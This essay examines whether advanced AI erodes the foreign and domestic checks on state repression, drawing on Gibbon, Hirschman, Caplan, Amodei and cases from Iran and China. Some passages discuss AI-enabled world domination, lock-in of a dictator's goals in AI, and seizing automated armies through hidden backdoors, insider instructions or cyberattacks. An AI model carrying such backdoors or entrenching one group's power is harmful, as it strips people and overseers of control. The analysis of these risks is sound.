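# Whether advanced AI reduces the external constraints on state repression

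## How other countries can limit what a government does at home

A government that mistreats its own people can face consequences from abroad. Some people leave, taking their work and taxes with them, and rival states recruit those they find useful. Neighbouring countries resent the cost of refugees, and other governments may impose sanctions. Political writers have seen such pressures as a check on tyranny since at least the eighteenth century. More recently, some have argued that artificial intelligence will weaken these pressures.

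The classic statement of this idea is in *The Constitution In The Age Of The Antonines*, a chapter of the history of Rome that the English historian Edward Gibbon began publishing in 1776. Gibbon compared the Europe of his day with the Rome of emperors like Nero and Domitian. Europe was divided into many independent states with similar religion, language and manners. Gibbon argued that even a European tyrant with no conscience and no opposition at home would be restrained by the example of other rulers, their censure, the advice of allies and the fear of enemies. Anyone he persecuted could escape to another country and find safety, a decent living, freedom to complain and perhaps "the means of revenge". But the Roman empire "filled the world", which made the world "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. Beyond the frontier were ocean, desert, hostile tribes whose language the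 fugitive did not speak, and dependent kings who would hand him back to please Rome. In a footnote, Gibbon describes a Roman knight who tried to flee to Parthia, the rival power in the east, under Tiberius. The knight got only as far as the straits of Sicily, and although Tiberius punished almost everything, he saw so little danger in the example that he did not punish the attempt.

Gibbon made only a modest claim for the European arrangement. He called the restraint "gentle", and the person it protects in his account is somebody a ruler has noticed, with talents to offer a new patron. A peasant with no money and no second language had less protection. Gibbon also thought a world empire need not be cruel. He considered the years from the death of Domitian to the accession of Commodus (96 to 180) the happiest in human history, though the emperors of those years held absolute power. He was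 troubled that this happiness depended on the character of one man, whose subjects had nowhere to go when that character changed.

### Repression, exit and voice

Christian Davenport's *State Repression and Political Order* (2007) defines repression as the actual or threatened use of physical sanctions against people or organisations inside a state's territory, to penalise them and deter activities or beliefs that the authorities see as a challenge. This includes harassment, spying, bans, arrests, torture and mass killing, but not ordinary policing of theft and violence. Violating freedom of travel also counts, so a government that confiscates a critic's passport is already repressing him, as well as making it easier to act against him later. The definition does not cover harassing an exile in another country, which is called transnational repression.

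According to Davenport, early researchers saw repression as a sort of pathology that certain political and economic systems were bound to produce. Later researchers saw it as a decision in which leaders weigh the benefits of coercion against its drawbacks, consider other means of control, and ask how likely coercion is to work. An external constraint is one of those drawbacks, a consequence that a government faces for repression because other states exist. Davenport noted in 2007 that policy makers and activists constantly discussed international influences but quantitative researchers mostly ignored them.

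How much a government loses through emigration depends a good deal on exit cost, meaning what a person must pay or risk to leave one country and be admitted to another. Someone may hold a valid passport but find that no country will give them a visa. Gibbon's fugitive from the Roman Empire faced his worst problems after crossing the frontier, if he got that far.

"Exit" in this sense comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who paired it with "voice" in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied customer can complain or buy elsewhere, and a dissatisfied citizen can protest or emigrate. The book dealt only briefly with states, so Hirschman returned to them in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). He thought economists had focused so much on competition that they overlooked voice, while political scientists had studied protest and participation but neglected the people who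 leave. Hirschman later admitted that his book had assumed exit generally required no sacrifice, whereas voice took time and effort. That is roughly true of switching brands of soap, but an emigrant may have to give up a profession, a language and most of a family.

Leaving is very easy in some societies, and those societies tend not to have states. Hirschman quotes the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss on the Nambikuara of central Brazil in the 1940s. If a chief was too exacting, kept too many women for himself or failed to find food when it was scarce, families left for a band they thought better run, and within a few months a band's membership could change beyond recognition. Hirschman found similar habits in several African societies and argued that regular, easy exit helped keep large centralised governments from forming there. Every state therefore depends on its people finding it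 somewhat hard to leave. Most governments fall somewhere between the Nambikuara, who could leave easily, and Gibbon's Rome, where leaving was nearly impossible.

Emigration also removes people who might oppose the government, so a ruler may welcome some of it. The millions of Europeans who left for America before the First World War included a fair number of actual or potential anarchists, socialists and reformers. A study of Italy in the decade before the war found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. Hirschman thought it obvious that an authoritarian regime gains strength in the short run when its dissenters emigrate.

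### Four channels

Most plainly, a repressive government can lose people and what they produce to other countries. Eighteenth-century writers first noticed this kind of loss with money. Montesquieu believed that the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that made merchants' wealth hard to find and easy to send abroad, had compelled rulers to govern more wisely than they would have chosen to. Adam Smith argued that land cannot move and its value is no secret, but that the owner of capital is "a citizen of the world" and will take his capital away from a government that pries too much in order to tax him. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot extended the idea to people, writing that the asylum America offered to the oppressed would oblige the governments of Europe to be "just and enlightened".

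Hirschman, who collected these passages, was less optimistic. He observed that by the 1970s capital often fled countries that were planning to tax the privileges of the rich or share out the gains from growth, and that the threat of flight could block such reforms. Capital flight therefore does put pressure on governments, but not necessarily against repression, since an investor may be comfortable with a government that jails trade unionists.

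*Divided We Stand, United We Fall* (Karayalcin 2008) turned the older argument into a formal model to help explain why Europe overtook the empires of the East. In the model, rulers of rival states compete for a tax base that can move, so they have to offer relatively secure property rights. An empire leaves people fewer places to go, which gives its ruler a "captive tax base". The model deals with property, and it leaves open whether the same competition protects a poor religious minority, whose members may pay little tax.

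When is the threat to leave a serious one? A small calculation in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives an answer, in an odd setting. The paper treats superintelligent AIs as bandits far too strong for people to resist. Let H be the harm that people suffer from theft in each period, f the cost of living as a fugitive in each period, and δ (between 0 and 1) the weight they put on the next period relative to this one. Those who stay lose H for ever, worth H/(1 − δ) today. Those who flee suffer one last theft and then pay f in every later period, a total of H + fδ/(1 − δ). Fleeing is at least as good when

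H + fδ/(1 − δ) ≤ H/(1 − δ),

and this reduces to H ≥ f. If being robbed hurts more than being a refugee, the threat is credible, and bandits who know it compete by taking less. The paper calls the result a "market for theft". If people cannot flee, or the bandits collude, or one of them far outmatches the rest, people face a monopolist.

With governments in place of the AIs, the model expresses Gibbon's contrast in algebra. It assumes that flight costs the same in every period, so the discount factor δ drops out. Real refugees also face a one-off cost F at the start, such as a smuggler's fee, a bribe or the loss of a house. With F included, the condition for flight becomes δ(H − f)/(1 − δ) ≥ F. People must then care enough about the future and be able to cover F at the start, so the poorest may stay even when H is very large.

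When people flee repression, the countries they reach must provide shelter, schooling and policing, and face political disputes over all of it. The cost to these countries is called the refugee externality because it falls on states that did not cause it. It gives neighbouring states a selfish reason to care about repression across the border, probably a stronger one than sympathy. They may press the persecuting government to stop, or back its enemies. They may also close their own borders, which is often cheaper but shifts the burden onto the people trying to flee by making it harder to escape.

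Foreign governments, courts and trading partners can also punish repression that does not harm them directly. Governments can cut off trade or aid, freeze assets and, in rare cases, invade. Courts can indict officials, who then have to be careful about where they travel. Banks, as Hirschman mentions, can refuse to renew their loans to a country that seems out of line. *The Death and Life of State Repression*, a book based on a database of repressive spells from 1976 to 2006, found no support for the remedies that the international community favours, namely shaming, international law, military intervention and sanctions. In its account, repression tends to persist unless something disturbs the ruling group, and what reduced or stopped it was mostly democratisation. This evidence is discouraging, but it misses cases where the threat of sanctions was enough, because sanctions are not imposed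 on a ruler who holds back for fear of them.

The fourth cost is that people who leave may strengthen a rival. A government loses an engineer's work when he moves to a neutral country, but if he moves to an enemy, it also faces whatever he helps the enemy build. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development*, argues that Europe's division made it almost impossible for rulers and churches to suppress heterodox ideas, because thinkers and scientists could move around the continent, beyond any single ruler's control. In a sample of creative people, he found that movement varied by country and period, so some had more of this protection than others. According to an essay on VoxEU, a site where economists write for a general audience, no ruler ever united Europe as the Mongols and the Ming united China, and European rulers competed for the best intellectuals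 and artisans.

Rivalry with other states does not seem to be enough on its own to make rulers share power. In *Violent Conflict and Political Development over the Long Run*, Dincecco and Wang (2017) found that war was very common in both Europe and China, but representative government flourished only in Europe.

Rival states can weaken a regime without recruiting anyone. In an essay against world government for the libertarian Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that freer rivals have historically been the greatest threat to the survival of totalitarian regimes. They may overthrow such a regime, as the Allies did in Germany, or their example may unsettle its subjects, as the West's did in eastern Europe in the late 1980s. This second threat is hard to measure, and it resembles what Gibbon called the "example of his equals", except that here the regime's survival is at stake.

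### Constraints at home

All four of these constraints come from outside the country, and they can limit a ruler even when nobody at home dares to resist him. Internal constraints include revolts, strikes and soldiers refusing orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes two that depend on the security forces. A government cannot antagonise its police and army too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. The paper predicts that automation will weaken both constraints.

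A ruler can face internal constraints without external ones. In Gibbon's history of Rome, no foreign power restrained Caligula or Domitian, but members of their own households killed both men in their palaces. External pressure can also work through internal constraints. Sanctions, for instance, may restrain a government mainly by leaving it short of money to pay its soldiers.

### An illustrative sum

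A toy formula with made-up numbers helps to show where people disagree:

External cost = e · v · N + p · S

In the formula Nev + pS, N is the number of people a government targets, e is the share of them who leave, and v is each person's yearly net value to the state, roughly the taxes and useful work they provide minus what the state spends on them. The chance that foreign states respond is p, and S is the loss their response would cause. The first term covers departures, and the second covers both burdened neighbours and foreign punishment. The formula has no separate term for a rival's gain, and the simplest way to count it is to raise v when people leave for a hostile country.

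Suppose the government targets 100,000 people, each worth $2,000 a year to it, and a fifth of them leave. Over one year, the departures cost it 0.2 × 100,000 × $2,000, or $40 million. If there is also a 5% chance of a foreign response that would cost it $1 billion, the expected cost of that response is 0.05 × $1 billion, or $50 million. The total expected cost is $90 million.

Now suppose that only 2% manage to leave and the chance of a response falls to 1%. The departures cost $4 million and the expected punishment $10 million, for a total of $14 million. The total has fallen by about five-sixths, although the government is treating the same 100,000 people in the same way.

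Whether the drop in external cost changes what the government does depends on the leader's other costs and benefits. Suppose silencing these people is worth $60 million to the regime, and the internal costs, such as police overtime and some risk of riots, come to $20 million. The regime would not repress them at an external cost of $90 million, but it would at $14 million. If it valued their silence at $200 million, it would repress them in both cases, and at $10 million it would do so in neither. The drop changes the decision only if the regime values their silence at between $34 million and $110 million, the total costs of repression after and before the drop.

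The formula covers only one year. People who never return cost the state another $40 million each year, or about $400 million over a decade before discounting, while S may be a one-time loss. Over a long horizon, departures could therefore matter more than sanctions, though only to a ruler who expects to stay in power. The value v can also be negative. If the people who leave are mostly critics whom the state would otherwise have to watch or imprison, their departure saves money, and the first term becomes an incentive to drive them out. Whatever lowers e will probably lower p too, because fewer refugees means fewer annoyed neighbours.

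The dispute about advanced AI, meaning systems like those in use in 2026 and their expected successors, is largely about e, v and p. On e, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of monitoring whole populations. A state that can watch everybody may spot those preparing to leave, although heavier surveillance also gives people a stronger reason to leave. On v, *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI usage, compares a future state that lives on revenue from AI capital to an oil state that needs little labour from its citizens. On p, the worry is that there may be nobody left to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that explosive growth makes one country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, and so a world government in practice. People would then have nowhere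 to go, and both e and p would fall to zero.

The other half of the dispute is about the starting values, which advances in AI do not affect. If sanctions and shaming had as little effect between 1976 and 2006 as *The Death and Life of State Repression* reports, then a 5% chance of a billion-dollar response was already too high an estimate. Someone who thinks the external cost was always closer to $14 million than $90 million will see little constraint for AI to remove.

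## The case that AI removes these limits

AI can free governments from external constraints only if those constraints limited them in the past. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, the economist Bryan Caplan explained how such constraints might have limited the most repressive states of the twentieth century. He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake its people, with an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the press, the army and the economy.

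### Caplan's dilemma

Caplan doubts that ordinary subjects ever threatened such governments much. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their hold on power was secure even while millions starved. Change came from their successors. Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but released most of its slave labourers and killed far fewer people. Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms grew until the Soviet Union fell apart. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, though Caplan suspects it would have had the same trouble with succession.

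Caplan argues that the successors softened mainly because they could see other countries. People in freer states were plainly richer and happier, and senior officials, who were the most likely to see this for themselves, lost faith in their own system. A regime can avoid this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But totalitarian economies are bad at inventing things, and one that can't borrow ideas from abroad falls behind its rivals, perhaps so far that foreign powers can remove its government at little risk.

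Unlike Gibbon's constraint, this one works without anyone having to flee. It acts on people at the top and takes decades. It did not save the 30 million people who, by Caplan's figures, died in Mao's Great Leap Forward. It also has little effect on ordinary dictatorships because, as Caplan says in a footnote, many authoritarian governments provide reasonable prosperity and can safely let their people see the world. For most repressive governments, then, the relevant pressure is competition between states to keep their population and capital, which he mentions only briefly.

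A totalitarian regime can escape the dilemma in two ways, which are the two dangers Caplan names. One is technology that solves the succession problem, so that contact with foreigners no longer produces reformers. He imagines brain scans that find secret sceptics in the party, drugs that make people docile, genetic screening, and life extension for the dictator. He does not include better surveillance. He argues that jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet Union afraid after Stalin, and that cameras would not expose a doubter in the Politburo.

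The other danger is movement towards world government. A totalitarian world state could stagnate safely, because it would have no rivals to keep up with and its citizens would have no neighbours to envy. A world of a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable, though every additional country raises the chance that one liberalises and makes the others look bad. Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, perhaps through regional unions like the European Union or out of fear of some global threat, but he worries that it might later become totalitarian.

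Caplan also put numbers on this, though he admitted he was guessing. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for 1,000 more. That chance dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. With cheap genetic screening for personality, he put the risk at 3% if parents kept control of reproduction and 10% if governments regulated it heavily. On these figures, the number of states can change the risk 250-fold, while control of the technology changes it about threefold. Suppose the number of countries either does not fall or falls to one. Caplan's 5% then implies about a 20% chance that it falls to one (0.25q + 0.001(1 − q) = 0.05, where q is that chance). Most of his 5% therefore comes from a fairly high estimate of the odds of a world state.

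### Nowhere else to go

Ilya Somin, whose Cato Institute essay against world government cites Caplan, focuses more on people who might want to leave. He posted an earlier version, *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, in 2017. Somin calls emigration "voting with your feet" and considers it in some ways better than voting in elections. One ballot almost never changes the result, so voters have little reason to learn much, whereas people who move get a different government and have a strong reason to learn about it first. A world government would take away that option, because there would be no other government to move to.

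People would still have a voice in a democratic world state, but Somin doubts it would stay democratic. He supposes a 1% chance of dictatorship each year and says that this adds up to 37% over a century. At that rate, the chance would actually be about 63%, because 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is the chance of avoiding dictatorship for all 100 years. Even so, he guesses that a world government would be far less than 50% likely to become totalitarian within a century or two.

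Somin concedes that a world state might remove the barriers that national governments now use to keep out most would-be migrants, so people could at least move between its regions. This concession matters a good deal for poor people. He replies that many governments restrict movement even inside their own borders, and that states can open up to migrants without merging. But his concession shows that the existence of many independent governments protects only those people whom some other government will admit.

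### How AI enters the argument

Neither argument depends on AI, and Caplan thought AI would not change his. Bostrom had suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country could keep its monopoly long enough. Many later writers disagree with him on this.

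The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours took up Caplan's argument in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in 2020 that AI could monitor in detail everything that happens in public places, physical and online, and so make regimes far more stable than past ones. Caplan had dismissed surveillance, but the technology has changed. A camera records only how an official behaves, whereas a system that infers his private opinions from years of messages does more or less the job of Caplan's brain scan.

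A later 80,000 Hours article divides the danger into three steps. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, then dominate much of the world by force or by capturing a great power, and then entrench itself. Past regimes fell to outside competition, resistance at home or a change of leaders, and AI might counter all of these. AI could give a regime a large military lead and help it find and crush opponents. The article also draws on a report on "lock-in" by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a dictator could instruct an AI system to go on pursuing his goals after his death, with error correction to keep the goals from drifting. 80,000 Hours put the chance of all this at below 1% over roughly the next century. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Caplan, since a steady 0.5% a century would add up to about 5% over ten centuries.

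von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, considers the other half of Caplan's dilemma, the fear of falling behind. His review of the literature lists several advantages that democracies have had over dictatorships, such as faster growth, success in war and better use of information. He argues that AI could erode them by automating labour and armies and by helping autocrats process information. If that is right, isolation would become cheaper, because a closed state whose AI did its research would have less need to send engineers abroad. It would still need the AI, though, and the states that have isolated themselves most are badly placed to build it. North Korea has no significant AI industry.

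Dario Amodei makes the best-known recent version of this case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He describes "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and calls AI-enabled autocracy one of its gravest dangers. Amodei runs Anthropic, which supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies and competes with Chinese developers. His proposals, including a ban on selling advanced chips to China, would probably also help his company. That is a reason to check his arguments, but not to dismiss them.

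### Four claims

Together, these writers support the claims that AI helps states stop people from leaving and repress those in exile, makes people dispensable to the state, and may let one state or bloc dominate the others.

Amodei writes of a totalitarian state that people can't escape. He says little about borders, but the tools he describes would apply there. A powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so, and drones could follow every citizen. A government with such a list could refuse passports to people who had not yet thought of leaving. Instead of sealing the border, it could let tourists and traders through and stop only the people it wanted to keep.

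Amodei also thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. He does not discuss exiles, but a government with such an AI could keep watching people who fled abroad, along with everyone they wrote to at home. Gibbon's fugitive could complain freely once he had escaped, but a modern exile who did so might put his relatives in danger.

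Governments need people both as workers and as enforcers, and AI might replace them in both roles. Rose Hadshar (2025) argues in *Extreme power concentration*, another 80,000 Hours profile, that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies supplied nearly all the revenue, that reason would disappear, and strikes would lose their force. Some writers call this the intelligence curse.

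The argument about enforcers is older. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) pointed out that a leader who automates repression needs no large police force and doesn't have to buy its loyalty. Amodei adds that there are often limits to how inhumane human agents will be. In a second essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he warns that a drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would object to.

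Of these limits, only the loss of workers is external. The need for willing enforcers is domestic, but it also affects the border, because a fugitive can bribe a human guard or appeal to his pity.

Amodei disagrees most sharply with Caplan's footnote about whether one country could dominate the others. He expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so the leading country might keep extending its lead. In the second essay, he writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Nuclear weapons might not prevent this, because AI might help locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and a takeover by propaganda might never offer a clear moment to retaliate. Hadshar describes a slower route in which one country keeps a monopoly on the best AI and outgrows all the others until it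 holds over 99% of the world's resources. She also lists reasons this may not happen, such as that AI's improvement of AI might stall and let countries that are behind catch up.

### Which claims need the others

In the toy formula for external cost, e · v · N + p · S, closing exits lowers e, the share of victims who leave, and making people dispensable lowers v, what each of them is worth to the state. Because e and v are multiplied, either change alone can remove the loss from departures. A government can persecute engineers it badly needs without losing them abroad if they can't get out, and it loses little when people it doesn't need leave.

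Closing exits also lowers p · S, the expected harm to the government from foreign reactions. Dispensability may raise it if the government drives out people it has no use for, so dispensability removes the external constraint entirely only if the exits are also closed or the neighbours are too weak to respond.

The claim about exiles can hold only if the other claims fail to some extent, since some people must have got out and there must be another country for them to live in. Surveillance abroad makes exile worse, which in the bandit model weakens the threat to leave. How far that surveillance can reach depends on the host country's defences, so in practice the claim holds only if the pursuing state is ahead of the host in AI.

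The argument from dominance doesn't depend on the other claims. A state without rivals faces no external constraint on repression, whatever its border guards do, although it might still face revolts and mutinies. It might also be a democracy that treats people decently. Hadshar notes that a ruler with no rivals could even have less reason to repress, because autocrats repress partly to protect their own power. She doesn't find this very reassuring, since spite and fanaticism would remain.

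Amodei argues that repression could become much worse even if several blocs had powerful AI and none could conquer the others. Each could still hold down its own population, which would have no such AI to resist with. This argument counters the hope that citizens will revolt, but it is a weaker reply to Caplan, who thought the danger to such regimes came from their own next generation of leaders. If one bloc stayed free and prosperous, the dilemma would still apply, unless AI had also solved the succession problem.

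He wants to use that rivalry. The second essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and trade among themselves, deny chips to adversaries, and require members to reject AI-powered repression. Those terms would also be an external constraint. If AI is as valuable as he expects, losing access to it might hurt more than past sanctions did, which would raise S.

### AI now and much stronger systems

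The four claims concern more than one technology. Amodei writes that China already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in its far west, but the panopticon he fears would go well beyond that. In January 2026 he described drone warfare as not yet fully autonomous and agreed that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs. In his second essay, he predicts powerful AI if progress continues at the same pace for only another year or two.

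One version of the claim about exits requires no forecast, because governments can already use AI, though with errors, to pick out people they want to stop from leaving. Even *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a critical article, objects to the systems' false predictions without disputing that they are in use. The claim about exiles rests partly on a forecast. Amodei writes in his second essay that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had exposed very real risks to cybersecurity, but reading all the world's messages would take far more than that.

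The arguments from dispensability and dominance depend mostly on AI systems that can replace workers in general and outthink other countries' armies. Someone who expects such systems to be rare, slow to spread or equally available to everyone can reject both arguments and still think that AI is making it harder for people to leave their country.

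## The case that AI changes little

Some people expect AI to make little difference to the external constraints on repression because they think those constraints were never strong. On this view, sanctions and shaming rarely stopped a determined government, and rulers were restrained instead by their need for soldiers, officials and workers who would obey. People who think this can still be very worried about AI, since it may end that need. Other sceptics think AI surveillance catches too many innocent people and misses too many opponents to give a government the control that Amodei fears.

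### How much pressure was there?

*The Death and Life of State Repression* finds that outside remedies did not end spells of repression, which is the main statistical support for the claim that external constraints were already weak. Governments have also expelled whole ethnic groups many times, even though neighbouring countries had to take the people in.

Iran is a recent example. Vilches Arguello (2026) recounts in *Iran protest death toll exposed* how protests began with a shopkeepers' strike in Tehran on 28 December 2025, amid renewed sanctions and a collapsing currency, and grew into a national movement to overthrow the Islamic Republic. On the evening of 8 January the government shut down the internet, and within about two days its forces had killed several thousand people.

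On 23 January the UN Human Rights Council voted 25 to 7, with 14 abstentions, to condemn the violations and extend a UN fact-finding mission by two years, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Human Rights Council Extends Iran Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). Iraq and Pakistan, which border Iran and could expect some of the people fleeing it, voted against. The former UN prosecutor Payam Akhavan wanted the Security Council to refer the killings to the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty Iran has not joined, but he admitted that politics made this unlikely.

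Five weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, but the executions continued. The UN mission counted at least 29 men executed over the protests between March and August, five of them in public, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). In September, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) described weekly executions of protesters and dissidents.

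Still, Iran is close to the worst case for outside pressure, because its leaders were fighting for survival. In the toy calculation, a regime that valued its critics' silence at $200 million repressed them whether doing so cost it $90 million abroad or $14 million. Leaders who face crowds in every province probably value silence more than anything other states can threaten to take from them. A government deciding whether to jail a few journalists has less at stake, so foreign pressure might change its decision.

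### The people a ruler needs

Rulers' own subjects may have restrained them more than foreigners did. The literature von Knebel reviews suggests that rulers often shared power because they needed something from their subjects. Offering soldiers political rights made it easier to raise large armies, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Rulers also needed taxes to pay for wars, and taxpayers asked for votes in return. By the late nineteenth century, British and American industrialists needed educated workers too.

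von Knebel gives less weight to the fear of an armed population, because heavily armed countries are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet Muammar Gaddafi fell only with the help of NATO air power.

This history makes internal constraints harder to separate from external ones. Rulers needed mass armies largely because other states had them. Without rivals, they would have had less reason to give their soldiers the vote in return for loyalty. In Libya, the decisive help came from abroad. So if AI lets governments fight without conscripts, it will weaken a constraint that citizens exercised at home but foreign rivals helped create.

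AI may also replace the people who put down unrest, as Amodei fears. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a state with good enough AI might predict protests and stop them before they put pressure on the government. Strikers and demonstrators matter now partly because rulers cannot be sure how their forces will react, and both developments would reduce that uncertainty.

Automated forces could also endanger the ruler. A plotter who wants to seize a human army has to win over officers, any of whom might report him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to seize an automated one: political subversion, a hidden backdoor, instructions that an insider slips into the system, or a cyberattack. A cyberattack is especially attractive because, if it succeeds, the attacker gains the weapons that the defender loses. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have studied whether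 a small group could use AI to stage a coup. That danger exists in democracies too, including those that foreign governments have never had to restrain.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that such states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which machines can only simulate. AI may also behave unpredictably, punishing it may achieve nothing, and automation may leave more citizens unemployed and resentful. The argument depends heavily on AI being hard to control. A drone that reliably follows orders is useful to a dictator even if its loyalty is only simulated.

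Human enforcers may not have been much of a check either, at least in the worst cases. According to eyewitness accounts in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026), Iranian commanders issued shoot-to-kill orders between 8 and 9 p.m. on 8 January. The Revolutionary Guards and the Basij, a volunteer militia under their command, carried out most of the killing that followed. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* mentions foreign Shia militias as well. Other countries can thus supply a regime with men who have no relatives in the crowd. Where a government already has forces like these, automation removes less of a check than the argument from internal constraints implies.

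A dictator's dependence on other people can even cause repression. An article in Fortune (2026) describes how dictators surrounded by powerful elites crack down on the opposition to reassure those elites and avoid a coup. Mexico's presidents cracked down on an opposition they had long tolerated, to compensate party insiders for reforms that threatened the insiders' influence. If AI freed a dictator from depending on such insiders, he would lose one motive for repression, but fewer people would be able to stop him.

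AI enforcers might refuse orders, as soldiers sometimes do. Anthropic's constitution, its published principles for its Claude models, compares Claude's right to refuse with that of a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. Military customers are also likely to see a weapon's ability to refuse orders as a defect. The department wanted to use Anthropic's AI for "any lawful purpose", and designated the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026.

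*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries might insist that their adversaries keep weapons under human control. The proposal concerns war, but if it worked it would also help protesters, because foreign pressure would keep in place soldiers who might refuse to shoot them.

### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, April 2026), Jason Anastasopoulos of the University of Georgia and Jie Lian of Harvard dispute the claim that AI lets a government find its opponents before they act. They concede that AI makes repression cheaper and faster, at least in the short run.

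A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the police investigate. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who may become angry, while raising it spares more innocent people but misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and think no improvement in computing power can remove it.

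Much of the trouble comes from the rarity of serious opponents. They imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99% accuracy. Suppose this means that it is right about 99% of threats and 99% of everybody else:

Real threats flagged = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

Innocent people flagged = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

About one in a thousand of the people flagged is a real threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention only "thousands" of false alarms, but the calculation gives ten thousand. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a program that flagged nobody would classify 99.999% of the population correctly.

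More generally, let b be the share of people who are real threats and f the share of innocent people whom the system flags. If the system catches nearly all the threats and b is small, the share of flagged people who are real threats is roughly b/(b + f). For half of the flagged people to be real threats, f has to be as small as b, which is one in 100,000 in this example.

These numbers leave out how people react to the system. They invent slang, change their routes, leave their phones at home or move their conversations offline. A model trained on last month's signals then does worse this month, so the government has to keep retraining it.

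Officials also distort the data. They have a reason to suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability, and they can inflate the threat to look busy when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies may exaggerate the reliability of the systems they sell. A leader who sees only the resulting scores could know less about the country than before while feeling better informed.

Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required major platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could affect public opinion and to report changes to them. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as evidence of a continuing argument inside the state about which errors are safer. They expect "threshold whiplash", in which governments tighten controls around sensitive moments, provoke a reaction, then loosen the controls abruptly and repair the damage with propaganda.

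Some argue that a surveillance system does not have to work well to frighten people, because citizens who believe the state sees everything will censor themselves. But a government that relies on this belief is partly bluffing, and visible failures can show citizens that it sees less than they thought.

### Health codes and headscarves

The main example is China's health code system during the Covid pandemic. It gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they could travel, enter public places or even leave home. Some people received red codes and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, when customers of several rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to protest about their frozen savings, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them away.

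In October 2022 a protester hung banners on Sitong Bridge in Beijing that attacked the "dictator". In November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text to censor, in what became known as the White Paper protests. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the Covid rules, while the police detained or pressured some of those who had taken part.

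The sequence fits threshold whiplash, but it is weak evidence about predicting dissent. The codes were meant to measure exposure to a virus, and a lockdown can enrage people whose codes are correct. The economy was under strain, which gave Beijing another reason to retreat. The government also seems to have had enough information to find some of the protesters afterwards.

In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite the China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests, as evidence that public dissent has kept rising as digital control has deepened. People still protest over unpaid wages and seized land despite censorship. Carrozza and colleagues accept that there might have been even more protest without the surveillance, so the rising count does not show how much protest surveillance prevents. They also stress that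 the Communist Party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which it built up over decades.

The claim that AI changes little is more plausible for China than for a weak state that has never been able to watch its people closely. Such a state can now buy part of China's surveillance system ready-made, and Carrozza and colleagues conclude that AI helps countries that are becoming autocratic more than it helps established autocracies.

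In September 2022, Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died in custody after Iran's morality police arrested her over the way she wore her headscarf, according to Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025). The government responded to the protests over her death partly by installing AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979, and the regime survived through extreme violence.

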